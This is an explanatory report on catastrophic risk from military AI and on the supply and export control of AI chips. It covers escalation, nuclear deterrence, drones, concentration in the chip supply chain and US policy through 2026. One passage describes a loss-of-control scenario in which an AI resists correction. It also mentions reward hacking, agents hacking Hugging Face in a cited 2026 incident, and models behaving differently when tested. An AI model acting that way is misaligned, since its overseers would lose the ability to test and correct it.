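# Which States Matter Most for Catastrophic Risk from Military AI and for the Supply of Its Hardware

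## How military AI could cause a catastrophe, and how its hardware is made and controlled

Military AI is artificial intelligence used by armed forces. It ranges from software that picks out vehicles in drone footage to systems that plan operations, attack computer networks or advise commanders. Catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that kills a very large number of people or permanently damages civilisation. People in this field worry most about nuclear war and the loss of human control over very powerful AI.

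Governments differ greatly in how much they can do about the risk of catastrophe from military AI or the supply of its hardware. Nine states have nuclear weapons: China, France, India, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. All nine are modernising their nuclear forces and investing in military AI, according to Vladislav Chernavskikh and Jules Palayer (2025) of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). The hardware for the most advanced AI comes mainly from the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands and Japan. Only the United States is in both groups. A government may therefore matter because it has nuclear weapons, or because a firm with no obvious connection to war has a factory in its country.

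### Five routes to catastrophe

The most familiar danger is a crisis that moves too fast for the people managing it. Suppose two nuclear-armed states are close to war, and one side's decision-support system, software that analyses information and recommends military actions to a human, mistakes an exercise for preparation for an attack. The officer on duty has only a few minutes and cannot see how the system reached its conclusion, so he passes the warning up. The head of state has missiles that can launch within minutes, fears losing them on the ground, and orders a launch, although no attack was coming. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) likewise argues that escalation can result from the interaction of automated systems, human decisions, incomplete information and pressure to respond.

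There is some evidence for each link. SIPRI divides the work of decision-support systems into describing a situation, predicting what comes next and recommending what to do, and it is particularly concerned about prediction. Software can compute where a ballistic missile will land because the missile's path follows known physics. It is far worse at inferring an adversary's intentions from its movements, and nuclear deterrence depends largely on intentions. Another danger is automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it, which armed forces knew about long before machine learning. Stanislav Petrov is the standard example of someone who resisted it. In 1983 the Soviet officer saw a warning of five American missiles, reasoned that a real attack would be much bigger, and did not report it. SIPRI also cites a 2024 experiment by Rivera and colleagues in which large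 language models, playing out fictional crises, often chose escalatory options. This is weak evidence, because the models are long out of date and no lives were at stake.

Speed makes matters worse when both sides automate. On 6 May 2010, share-trading programs reacting to one another helped push the Dow Jones index down by more than 9 per cent within minutes, and human investors deepened the fall by selling too. In 2018 Paul Scharre of CNAS, a Washington think tank, warned that military systems could start a "flash war" in a similar way. Kyle Brown, Julian Gould and Jesse Hamilton develop the comparison in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war*. Stock exchanges can now halt trading when prices move too fast because one body runs each exchange, but no single body controls a battlefield. The three propose a treaty under which every side's systems would pause once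 some measure of escalation passed a limit, but concede that an aggressor might gain by staying just below it.

The comparison with trading is limited because a trading program could complete a sale by itself, whereas no government has said that it lets AI launch a nuclear weapon. The closest example is the Soviet "dead hand", a system for retaliating if the leadership was dead. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) treats it as a precedent for automating the decision to launch. A flash war would more likely begin among drones, air defences and cyber tools, and turn nuclear because frightened people decided to launch.

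Some states are more exposed to this risk than others. Russia and the United States keep missiles on alert so that they can launch on warning, before incoming warheads land. China and India normally store their warheads apart from the launchers, which gives them time to discover a mistake. In France, Russia and the United States, one person can order nuclear use, while China may require a collective decision. SIPRI also describes a risk from entanglement. American early-warning satellites watch for both conventional and nuclear attacks, so a cyberattack on one of them during a conventional war could look like the start of a nuclear war. A later paper, SIPRI (2026), describes the paths to nuclear use as growing more numerous and harder to predict.

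Better detection could also lead to nuclear war by weakening deterrence. Deterrence rests on the second-strike force, the nuclear weapons that can survive an attack and retaliate, which are mainly on submarines and mobile launchers. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, Nikita Lalwani explained that a first strike is suicidal as long as the victim can still do unacceptable damage in return. If AI could sift sonar, radar and satellite data well enough to find these hidden weapons, the side that found them might be tempted to strike, and a side that feared discovery would have a reason to fire before it lost the chance.

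According to AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, a disarming strike would require the attacker to outrun or disable launch on warning, track every missile submarine in real time and destroy them all within minutes, and catch the mobile launchers that Russia and China can disperse when tension rises, all in the same strike. Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026) examines technologies that might make submarines easier to detect and finds that only one, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, improves detection, and only gradually. Sanchez thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely in the coming decades. That finding does not cover launchers on land, and a forecast over decades is bold when AI is speeding up research itself. SIPRI researchers take a middle position, expecting large and varied arsenals to stay survivable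 in the near term while the smaller forces of India, Pakistan and North Korea may become more vulnerable.

What states believe about AI may matter as much as what it can do. Rendall and colleagues report the political scientist James Fearon's view that countermeasures would thwart even a superintelligence hunting for submarines. They reply that an unjustified fear of a first strike could still make states quick to launch their own weapons. The Global Challenges Foundation (2025) likewise says that one way AI could weaken deterrence is by eroding states' confidence in their ability to strike back. This may already be happening in China. SIPRI thinks that worry about American conventional weapons, which are becoming more autonomous, is probably one cause of China's nuclear build-up. If so, an arms race can happen even if submarines stay hidden.

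Cheap autonomous weapons are dangerous because they can be used in large numbers. Once activated, an autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action; Scharre, speaking to 80,000 Hours, described it as a weapon that makes its own decisions about whom to kill. Remotely piloted drones need pilots, whereas the size of an attack with autonomous weapons is limited by how many factories can produce, since the software costs nothing to copy. Small states and armed groups can then mount attacks that used to require an air force.

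Drone attacks alone are the least convincing way to reach a death toll on the nuclear scale, since killing ten million people at one per drone would take ten million drones that all got through. The greater danger is that drone attacks could lead a nuclear power to use its nuclear weapons. Ukraine has used AI-enabled drones against Russian strategic bomber bases and an early-warning radar, and Russia's 2024 nuclear doctrine names drones among the aerospace attacks that could lead it to use nuclear weapons. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), which studies wars among smaller powers, finds its best evidence for this kind of link, in which such wars serve as testing grounds for new military AI and entangle great-power patrons. The paper regards catastrophic terrorism as a clear pathway of uncertain size, and it does not claim that small wars rival great-power war as a source of catastrophe.

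Loss of control is more speculative. In one scenario, a government comes to believe that its rival is about to field a far more capable AI system, so it cuts testing short and connects its own system to planning staffs, cyber units and weapons. The system pursues something other than what its makers wanted, and by the time anyone notices, it has the access and skill to resist correction. The underlying difficulty is known as the alignment problem. Developers train AI partly by rewarding it for results, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn the reward. Rendall and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an independent evaluator, of a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. They also note that leading systems can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently, which weakens the tests that a hurried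 government would rely on.

Good evidence therefore supports the early links of this chain. There is no evidence for the step from agents that break rules to one that permanently escapes human control, and perhaps there could be none until it happened. In a 2023 survey, 40 per cent of AI researchers put the chance of power-seeking AI by 2043 at 50 per cent or more. Fearon doubts that anyone can say much about a superintelligence that is by definition beyond present understanding; Rendall and his co-authors answer that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. The argument applies to particular states because the danger comes from haste in the race to develop AI. Only countries with leading AI developers can take part in that race, which today means the United States and China.

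States could also go to war over the hardware. Taiwan, which China claims, makes nearly all leading AI chips. The more Beijing and Washington believe that AI determines who is powerful, the more each will fear the other controlling Taiwan's chip plants, and the harder it will be to settle a blockade or a naval incident. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would therefore make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate into war between two nuclear-armed states. They are more doubtful that a state would deliberately attack a rival to stop its AI programme. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine them bombing a nuclear power's data centres over what looks like harmless research. As a counterexample, Rendall and colleagues cite the Cuban missile crisis, when the United States risked nuclear war rather than accept a rival's gain.

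China's claim to Taiwan predates AI chips by decades, so chips raise the stakes of an existing dispute. War would probably wreck Taiwan's chip plants or halt their production, which gives both sides a reason to hold back, at least until one side decides it can manage without the plants.

### From design software to data centre

An AI chip is a processor built for the huge amount of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. "Compute" is the field's term for the processing capacity these chips provide. The path of one chip, Nvidia's H200, shows where compute comes from.

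Engineers at Nvidia, an American company, lay out the circuits of its AI chips with specialised design software. The leading suppliers of this software include two American companies, Synopsys and Cadence. MacroPolo's *AI Chips Supply Chain Map* lists them alongside Arm, a Japanese-owned British firm that licenses processor designs to others. Nvidia and most of its competitors, including Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, do not manufacture the chips they design. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the end of 2025 Nvidia accounted for about half of all AI chips sold and over 66 per cent of the AI computing capacity in use. China's Huawei had roughly 6 per cent of the chips in 2025.

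The file goes to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates nearly all of the world's AI chips, whoever designed them. TSMC starts with polished discs of silicon, called wafers, and processes them with a long series of chemicals and machines. Wccftech, a technology news site, points to wafer makers in South Korea and Germany and to chemical companies in Asia. The machines come mainly from the United States, Japan and the Netherlands. The most demanding ones print circuits on silicon with light, a process called lithography. Older lithography machines use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines.

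TSMC's plant makes the logic die, the part of the chip that calculates. Ordinary memory would supply data too slowly, leaving the die idle most of the time, so manufacturers place stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States supply almost all of this memory. It accounted for about two-thirds of what the four big American designers spent on components at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Their total spending on components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025.

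The next step is advanced packaging, which places the die and the memory stacks side by side on a thin layer of silicon wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. TSMC dominates this step too.

The main bottleneck in AI chip production changes over time. Epoch AI found that packaging limited production in late 2024 and early 2025. TSMC then added packaging capacity, and memory became the limit, with all three makers effectively sold out and the shortage likely to last through 2027. The supply of logic chips was never as tight, since the four designers took only about 11 per cent of the world's leading-edge wafers and could outbid phone makers for more. Any ranking of states by their control over AI hardware therefore holds only for a particular period. Decisions in Taipei matter most when packaging is short, though a memory shortage may make decisions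 in Seoul matter as much.

Finished chips are installed in servers, and thousands of servers are housed together in a data centre. Each chip draws around 1,000 watts at full load, and the world's AI data centres had a total power capacity of tens of gigawatts by late 2025. A data centre can be built anywhere that has electricity, a good connection and permission to buy the chips, so countries with no chip industry can host one. The chips' inputs have already travelled widely by then. *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, quotes an estimate that the inputs to a typical chip could cross borders 70 times or more.

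### How concentrated each step is

A chokepoint is a step in a supply chain with so few suppliers that one or two states can close it. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, puts a number on how few. The measure is the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which competition authorities use to judge mergers. Take each supplier's share of the market as a fraction, square it, add up the squares and multiply by 10,000:

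HHI = 10,000 × (s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²)

Squaring gives large suppliers extra weight. Four equal firms score 10,000 × 4 × 0.25² = 2,500, and a monopoly scores 10,000. American agencies treat anything above 1,800 as highly concentrated. TSMC does about 90 per cent of advanced packaging, so Akimitsu gives packaging a score of 10,000 × 0.9² = 8,100. He omits small suppliers when a source gives only their combined share, so such scores are minimums. If a single rival held the other 10 per cent, packaging would score 8,200. Leading-edge lithography scores 10,000 because ASML has no competitor.

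| Step | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use of leading AI models | 19% (largest firm) | about 1,150 | 8.7 |
| Cloud data centres | 63% (three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip design software | 74% (three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (largest firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| EUV lithography | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 | 1.0 |

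The last column is 10,000 divided by the index. Akimitsu's figures date from July 2026. For some other steps he gives only a leading share: 92 per cent of leading-edge logic manufacture is in Taiwan, and five firms have 90 per cent of the wafer market. He also puts one firm's share of AI chips at about 86 per cent, well above Epoch AI's numbers for Nvidia. The two sources probably count different chips, since Google and Amazon make many for their own data centres, which an estimate of the open market would miss.

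A concentration index calculated by firm can understate how concentrated a market is among states. Market shares of 57, 22 and 21 per cent give exactly the memory figure of 4,174 (3,249 + 484 + 441), but two of the three firms are South Korean. Counting those two as one supplier gives South Korea nearly 80 per cent of the market and raises the index to about 6,600. Akimitsu shows a bigger gap among the developers of leading AI models, whose index is around 500 by firm but over 5,000 by country, because almost all of them are American or Chinese.

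Economists warn against inferring market power from concentration alone, since a firm may have a large share because its product is good, and its buyers may have alternatives. The warning has less force where no substitute exists, as with EUV machines. A state that controls a chokepoint has much more power to withhold supply than to overcharge. If an input makes up a share θ of a product's cost, a 1 per cent rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by about θ per cent. If a metal accounts for a thousandth of a chip's cost, doubling the metal's price makes the chip only 0.1 per cent more expensive, which few buyers would notice. Cutting off the metal would stop production, however much chipmakers were willing to pay.

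### The parts of a small drone

Hardly any of this applies to small attack drones, the weapon that has changed recent wars the most. A drone of this kind consists of a frame, electric motors with strong magnets, a battery, a camera, a radio and a few ordinary chips of the kind used in phones and cars. If it recognises targets by itself, one of those chips runs a small AI model trained beforehand. A data-centre AI chip would be useless on board because it needs about as much power as a microwave oven. Training the model may take a few data-centre chips, far fewer than the tens or hundreds of thousands used for a leading AI system.

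The bottlenecks in the drone's supply chain are mostly in China. Strong magnets need rare earths, and China mines 69 per cent of the world's supply and processes 90 per cent, on Akimitsu's figures. Batteries need graphite, of which China processes 93 per cent, and many also need cobalt, of which it refines 79 per cent. Cobalt can be avoided, and more than half of electric-car batteries now contain none. Rare earths are harder to replace, because magnets without them have roughly a tenth of the strength, and weak motors are a serious problem for a drone.

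China's share is concentrated at the refining stage, since the country has only 32 per cent of the world's graphite reserves and hardly any cobalt ore. Other countries could build refineries, given several years and some protection from cheaper Chinese material. For now, though, a ban on selling AI chips does almost nothing to limit swarms of cheap drones, and the Chinese government is best placed to restrict their production.

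### How an export control works

An export control is a law that forbids sending listed goods, software or services abroad without a government licence. The American system is the most elaborate. Suppose, for example, that a company wants to send a thousand H100s, Nvidia's flagship AI chip of 2022, to a customer in China.

The company looks first at the Commerce Control List, which the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security maintains. AI chips have their own entry, 3A090, which the bureau rewrote in October 2023 (Federal Register, 2023). A central test for such chips is total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations a chip performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. The H200 has more memory than the H100 but the same calculating power, which Introl's *BIS Reverses Course*, a data-centre contractor's guide,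 gives as 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

TPP = 989.5 × 16 = 15,832

TPP multiplies a chip's speed by the bit length of the numbers it works on. This closes a loophole, because an AI chip runs about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, and a measure of speed alone would give it two different scores. Halving the bit length offsets the doubled speed, so the TPP stays about the same.

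The company then applies for a licence. Officials consider what the item is, where it is going, who will use it and for what. They may presume denial, in which case the application nearly always fails, or judge each case on its merits. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule of 15 January 2026 moved certain chips for China from presumed denial to case-by-case review, subject to conditions. The chips must have a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. The rule gives the H200 as an example, and the H100, with a TPP of 15,832, is also under the TPP limit. According to the copy of the rules that CustomsMobile checked in August 2026, an application must state the shipment's total TPP, here about 15.8 million, and include a purchase order.

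American export rules can restrict a sale because of who the buyer is, whatever the chip. The Entity List names companies, institutions and people that sellers need a licence to supply, including Huawei. Other rules restrict sales for certain end uses, such as making advanced chips in China, or forbid American citizens and firms to help with such work even when no American product is involved.

The licensing rules described so far bind exporters in the United States, but TSMC makes the H100 in Taiwan. The foreign direct product rule covers such cases by extending American licensing to goods that foreign factories make with American technology or software, or with equipment derived from either. In December 2024 the United States widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking machines that contain any American-origin chip, and it counted any chip made on American machines as American. CSIS concludes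 that effectively every chip in the world now meets that definition.

Even with a legal claim over every chip, the United States cannot stop every sale. Preventing diversion, in which controlled goods pass through a permitted buyer or country to a forbidden one, depends on customs officers and company lawyers far from Washington. Allied governments also have fewer tools than the United States. A CSIS comparison found that none has a real equivalent of the foreign direct product rule. Most can add items to their national control lists on their own authority, as the Netherlands and Japan did with chipmaking equipment in 2023. Adding an item to the joint list kept by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of exporting states, requires the agreement of every member, including Russia, and can take up to three years.

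Chips attract this effort partly because they are easier to track than software, which can be copied across a border in seconds. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider how governments could check one another's AI projects. They prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, because the chips have to pass through a narrow supply chain. The narrow supply chain that lets a state refuse to supply chips would also help inspectors count them.

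In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman named this kind of power "weaponised interdependence". International networks of trade and finance tend to run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can exploit it in two ways. As Akimitsu summarises, the state can deny an adversary access (the chokepoint effect) and gather information from whatever flows through the hub (the panopticon effect). Chip licensing does both, since Washington can shut a customer out by refusing a licence and can learn from purchase orders who wants how much computing power.

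A state's power over a supply chain depends on its authority over the hub, which may be in another country. ASML's machines are made in the Netherlands but contain American technology, so the Dutch and American governments both have a say over them. This power also weakens with use. Huawei lost access to TSMC and now has its chips made through a separate supply chain. A country harmed by one chokepoint will also look for others that it can control, as China has done with minerals.

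### Four questions for every state

A state's size or its military budget says little about its place in all this. Four questions get closer.

1. Which of the five routes does it affect? A government may bear on one and be irrelevant to the rest. The Netherlands has no nuclear weapons to launch in error, but its export licences influence who can build the most capable AI.
2. What can it do alone? Putting nuclear missiles on a lower state of alert takes one government's order. So does refusing a licence for a machine that nobody else makes.
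3. What can it do only with others? A chip ban fails if the buyer can get the same chip next door, and a pause in automated fighting is worth little unless the enemy's systems pause too.
4. How open is its policy to change? Some choices rest on a doctrine that has lasted for decades, others on a regulation that one department can rewrite in an afternoon. A state with great power and a fixed policy may deserve less attention than a weaker one that has yet to make up its mind.

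## The United States: the largest user of military AI and the author of the chip controls

The United States affects all five routes to catastrophe. It keeps nuclear missiles ready to launch on warning, and the president alone can order their use. Its conventional weapons add to Chinese worries about a disarming strike. It wants to buy drones in enormous numbers, and its companies build the most capable AI models. It decides which AI chips China may legally buy while arming Taiwan. Much of this policy is set by orders that a president or a cabinet secretary can replace without a vote in Congress, and several of those orders changed in 2026.

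### What the rules on autonomous weapons require

Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomous weapons, dates from 2012. Its latest published text, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This standard is looser than requiring a human "in the loop", a person who approves each attack. Many people believe that American policy has the stricter requirement, but Horowitz (2025), who oversaw the policy's last revision at the Pentagon, calls this a myth in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*.

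The appropriate level of human judgment depends on the weapon. A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles has seconds to act, so the crew's judgment may consist of deciding when to switch it on. A drone that searches a town for tanks seems to need closer supervision, but the directive does not specify how close.

The directive is stricter about procedure. A team that wants to build a new kind of autonomous weapon normally needs approval from senior officials before development begins and again before troops receive the weapon. It must also show that the weapon performs well under realistic conditions, according to a summary by the Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including supervised systems that defend a base or a ship against sudden attack. The deputy secretary can also waive the review when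 the military need is urgent. A law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defence committees about any waiver within 30 days and to give its reasons, according to a summary by AGORA, an archive of AI legislation.

On 5 June 2026 President Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days and annual reviews after that. The order, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), calls for the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command, but it does not mention the human-judgment standard. The update was due by 3 September, but as of early December the Pentagon did not appear to have published it.

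The directive's reach depends on how it defines an autonomous weapon. If software picks a target and an officer has ten seconds to approve the strike, the system does not count as one, even if the officer approves everything the software proposes, because the directive treats the officer as having selected the target. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends treating the whole chain from sensor to strike as a weapon system, which would bring such software under the rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favours tighter wording within the present framework. The wider definition looks better suited to the danger, because people readily defer to machines.

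Other Pentagon texts suggest which way the update may go. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* describes a targeting doctrine that the military revised in April 2026 without an announcement. In a new chapter on the future, the military foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and adds that the speed of war and adversaries' progress may require completely autonomous systems. It also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. The official was describing present practice, so the reply can be true even if the doctrine describes a different aim.

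The Pentagon also follows its existing guidelines unevenly. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a survey of officials in charge of ten of more than 300 military AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that six of the ten officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the department's "responsible AI" principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The sample is small, and some projects were at an early stage. The department has less excuse for its staffing. The office that teaches these principles across the department had filled three of its ten posts by February and was unlikely to fill the rest.

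Congress may put the human-judgment standard into law. The Senate Armed Services Committee included the standard in its draft of the annual defence bill, finished on 10 June, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. A related text from the Office of Senator Coons (2026) would make it policy to use autonomy and AI as much as practicable, with "continuous and rigorous human oversight". Neither text would ban any weapon, but if the final bill includes them, a future secretary could not drop the standard by rewriting a directive.

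### The AI strategy and the dispute with Anthropic

Defence secretary Pete Hegseth set out the Pentagon's AI strategy in a memo and a speech in January 2026 (the Department of War's *Remarks by Secretary of War Pete Hegseth at SpaceX*). In the memo, he promised an "AI-first" force and started seven flagship projects, including one on fighting with drone swarms and another on AI agents that help commanders with everything from planning a campaign to carrying out a strike. Troops were to get the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Hegseth also wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment, the trade-off most feared by people who worry about losing control of AI.

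The strategy required officials to put a clause permitting "any lawful use" into AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic, the American maker of the Claude models, was already supplying the Pentagon, including on classified networks. Anthropic's terms prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 Hegseth demanded that the company drop both limits. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused, saying that current models were not reliable enough to run weapons without a human.

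On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an adversary might exploit. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued in March, and a federal judge in California blocked the measures later that month. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

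The Pentagon's best argument was that an elected government, unlike a contractor, is accountable for how it fights, and that a supplier able to switch off its software during an operation might get soldiers killed. Anthropic could answer that a manufacturer usually knows the limits of its product better than the customer, and that "lawful" is a weak restriction where the law has not caught up with the technology.

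Trump's June memorandum made the Pentagon's position general policy. It requires that no company be able to disable, degrade or materially alter an AI system that the armed forces depend on unless the government knows and approves. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the policy, but can grant waivers of up to a year. In its guide *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring interprets this as aimed at AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products. A company can presumably still refuse to sell to the Pentagon, but it will struggle to attach conditions to a sale.

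The memorandum requires military AI to be reliable and controllable, and it orders testing for both. So the government now decides when a model is good enough for a weapon, though the GAO found its oversight thinly staffed. Suppliers have lost their veto, which removes a check from outside government, but that check was weak because a competitor stepped in within a day.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

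On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to build drones and robots for all the armed services. The military has 11 combatant commands, and the last new one was Space Command in 2019, according to The Korea Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities* (2026). Hegseth argued largely from cost, saying that cheap computing and commercial manufacturing have put precise weapons within the reach of many armies, while the United States still relies on some of the most expensive ones in the world. In Ukraine, drones account for an estimated 70 per cent of Russian casualties.

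The Pentagon had asked for the money in the spring. Its 2027 budget request included about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, roughly 240 times the office's previous funding of about $226 million. With every other budget line for drones and counter-drone weapons, the request approaches $74 billion, according to Inside Government Contracts' *The Pentagon's New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026). In April Hegseth was planning only a "sub-unified" command, which would have been part of an existing one.

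*Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports on a memo of 30 November that sets deadlines for the new command. The Pentagon is to send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command is to begin operating by 1 October. A president can create a combatant command on his own authority and notify Congress afterwards. However, The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* explains that the Senate must confirm the commander and that the budget and purchasing powers Hegseth described may need legislation. The Senate committee's defence bill would authorise a similar command with more limited purchasing powers, but in early December Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported weak support for the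 plan in the defence bill. If no law is passed, the memo provides for the secretary to delegate the powers he already has. Congress can therefore delay the command or withhold money from it, but probably cannot stop it.

The command's approved mission is to build and sustain cheap unmanned systems while "winning the cost exchange", which means making the enemy spend more on defence than the attack costs. The mission contains no rule on when a machine may fire, so Directive 3000.09 still governs that question. The command matters for catastrophic risk mainly because thousands of American systems operating close to Chinese or Russian ones would give both sides' machines many more chances to react to each other. The Army wants to speed up autonomous combat vehicles and autonomous artillery so that units have them by the 2028 financial year.

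### Humans in nuclear decisions

American governments have long said that a human will make any decision to use nuclear weapons. The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Biden administration's statement of nuclear policy, promised to keep a human in the loop for every action critical to "informing and executing" the president's decision. In October 2024 the administration turned that promise into a prohibition on certain uses of AI, in a framework accompanying the memorandum NSM-25.

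Trump's June 2026 memorandum rescinds NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include that framework. This does not mean that the Pentagon plans to automate a launch. No official has said so, and the memorandum provides for a classified annex that may contain a replacement. The memorandum also cannot repeal the defence act passed in December 2024, in which Congress declared that AI should not compromise the principle that carrying out the president's nuclear decisions requires positive human action.

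But the statute's principle concerns only how people execute a decision, whereas the earlier ban also covered how they inform it. A false warning does its damage at the informing stage. The president could publicly restore the wider promise alone, with little downside for the United States.

### Chip controls from 2022 to 2025

The controls on AI hardware began on 7 October 2022, when the Commerce Department required a licence to sell China any chip that scored at least 4,800 on the measure now called total processing performance (TPP) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100, then the standard chip for training AI, met both thresholds, with a score of 4,992 and a data rate of 600 gigabytes per second. The same rules restricted equipment for making advanced chips in China. Officials said that advanced chips helped China to develop weapons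 of mass destruction, speed up military decisions and improve autonomous military systems. A few weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States could no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in technologies such as advanced chips and needed as large a lead as possible.

Nvidia responded by designing chips that fell outside the rule. The H800 had the same computing power as the H100 but exchanged data with other chips at only 400 gigabytes per second, so it needed no licence. Chinese developers could still train large models on it with some extra engineering.

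In October 2023 the department dropped the data-exchange test and relied on TPP, requiring a licence for any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. To stop buyers from assembling the same power out of many smaller chips, the rule added performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 needed a licence if its density reached 5.92. A lower tier covered somewhat weaker chips, starting at a TPP of 2,400, or at 1,600 if the density was at least 3.2.

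Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368 on about 814 square millimetres of silicon:

2,368 ÷ 814 ≈ 2.9

The H20 therefore fell just outside every test. But it moved data to and from its memory faster than the H100 did. This speed matters a great deal when a model is answering questions, because the chip must repeatedly read the model's parameters from memory. The limits applied to calculating power, so they did not cover the memory speed that made the H20 useful.

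| Nvidia chip | TPP | Data exchange with other chips (GB/s) | Treatment of sales to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | licence needed from October 2022 |
| H800 | 15,832 | 400 | no licence needed until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | no licence needed until April 2025 |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | case-by-case licences from January 2026 |
| B200 (Blackwell) | 36,000 | 1,800 | presumption of denial |

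The December 2024 rules extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory, added about 140 companies to the Entity List and widened the foreign direct product rule. Chinese plants could make some logic dies by then but had little of the memory that has to sit beside them, so memory was a better target for controls.

A week before leaving office in January 2025, the Biden administration issued the most ambitious of the chip controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other arms-embargoed states could buy none. Every other country was limited to 790 million TPP, or about 50,000 H100s, until the end of 2027, although companies that met security conditions could exceed the cap. The administration wanted to stop diversion and keep the largest data centres in the United States and allied countries.

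Companies were to comply with the rule from 15 May 2025. On 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, saying that the rule would burden American companies and insult dozens of friendly governments by treating them as second-tier. No country reached a cap, so nobody knows whether the rule would have worked.

### The sale of older chips to China

The Trump administration then reversed its policy on the H20 twice in a few months. In April 2025 it required Nvidia to get a licence, which stopped sales. In July it promised to grant licences, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said that China could buy the much stronger H200, with the government taking a 25 per cent share.

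The Bureau of Industry and Security implemented this with a rule in January 2026. The rule's TPP limit also admitted AMD's MI325X, which falls just below it at about 20,900, but excluded Blackwell, the generation after the H200. Sellers had to have their chips tested by a third party, and could ship to China at most half as much of a product's computing power as they sold to American customers. By November 2026 the sales had ended. Nvidia said on its latest earnings call that it had stopped selling licensed H200s, the reporter Maggie Eastland wrote in early December. The company still earned $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in China and the surrounding region in the three months to October, but told investors to expect nothing from China in future.

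Supporters of selling older chips to China argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American software. Developers who learn on Nvidia's chips write programs for Nvidia's tools, and they would have to rewrite much of that work to switch to Huawei's. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology. Sales also shift revenue from Huawei to an American company that spends heavily on research. In September 2026 Nvidia and AMD warned that overly broad restrictions could push China to develop its own chips faster, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA, AMD Reportedly Push Trump To Ease China Restrictions In Defense Bill*. Supporters also argue that China has more reason to avoid a war over Taiwan while it depends on the island's chip plants.

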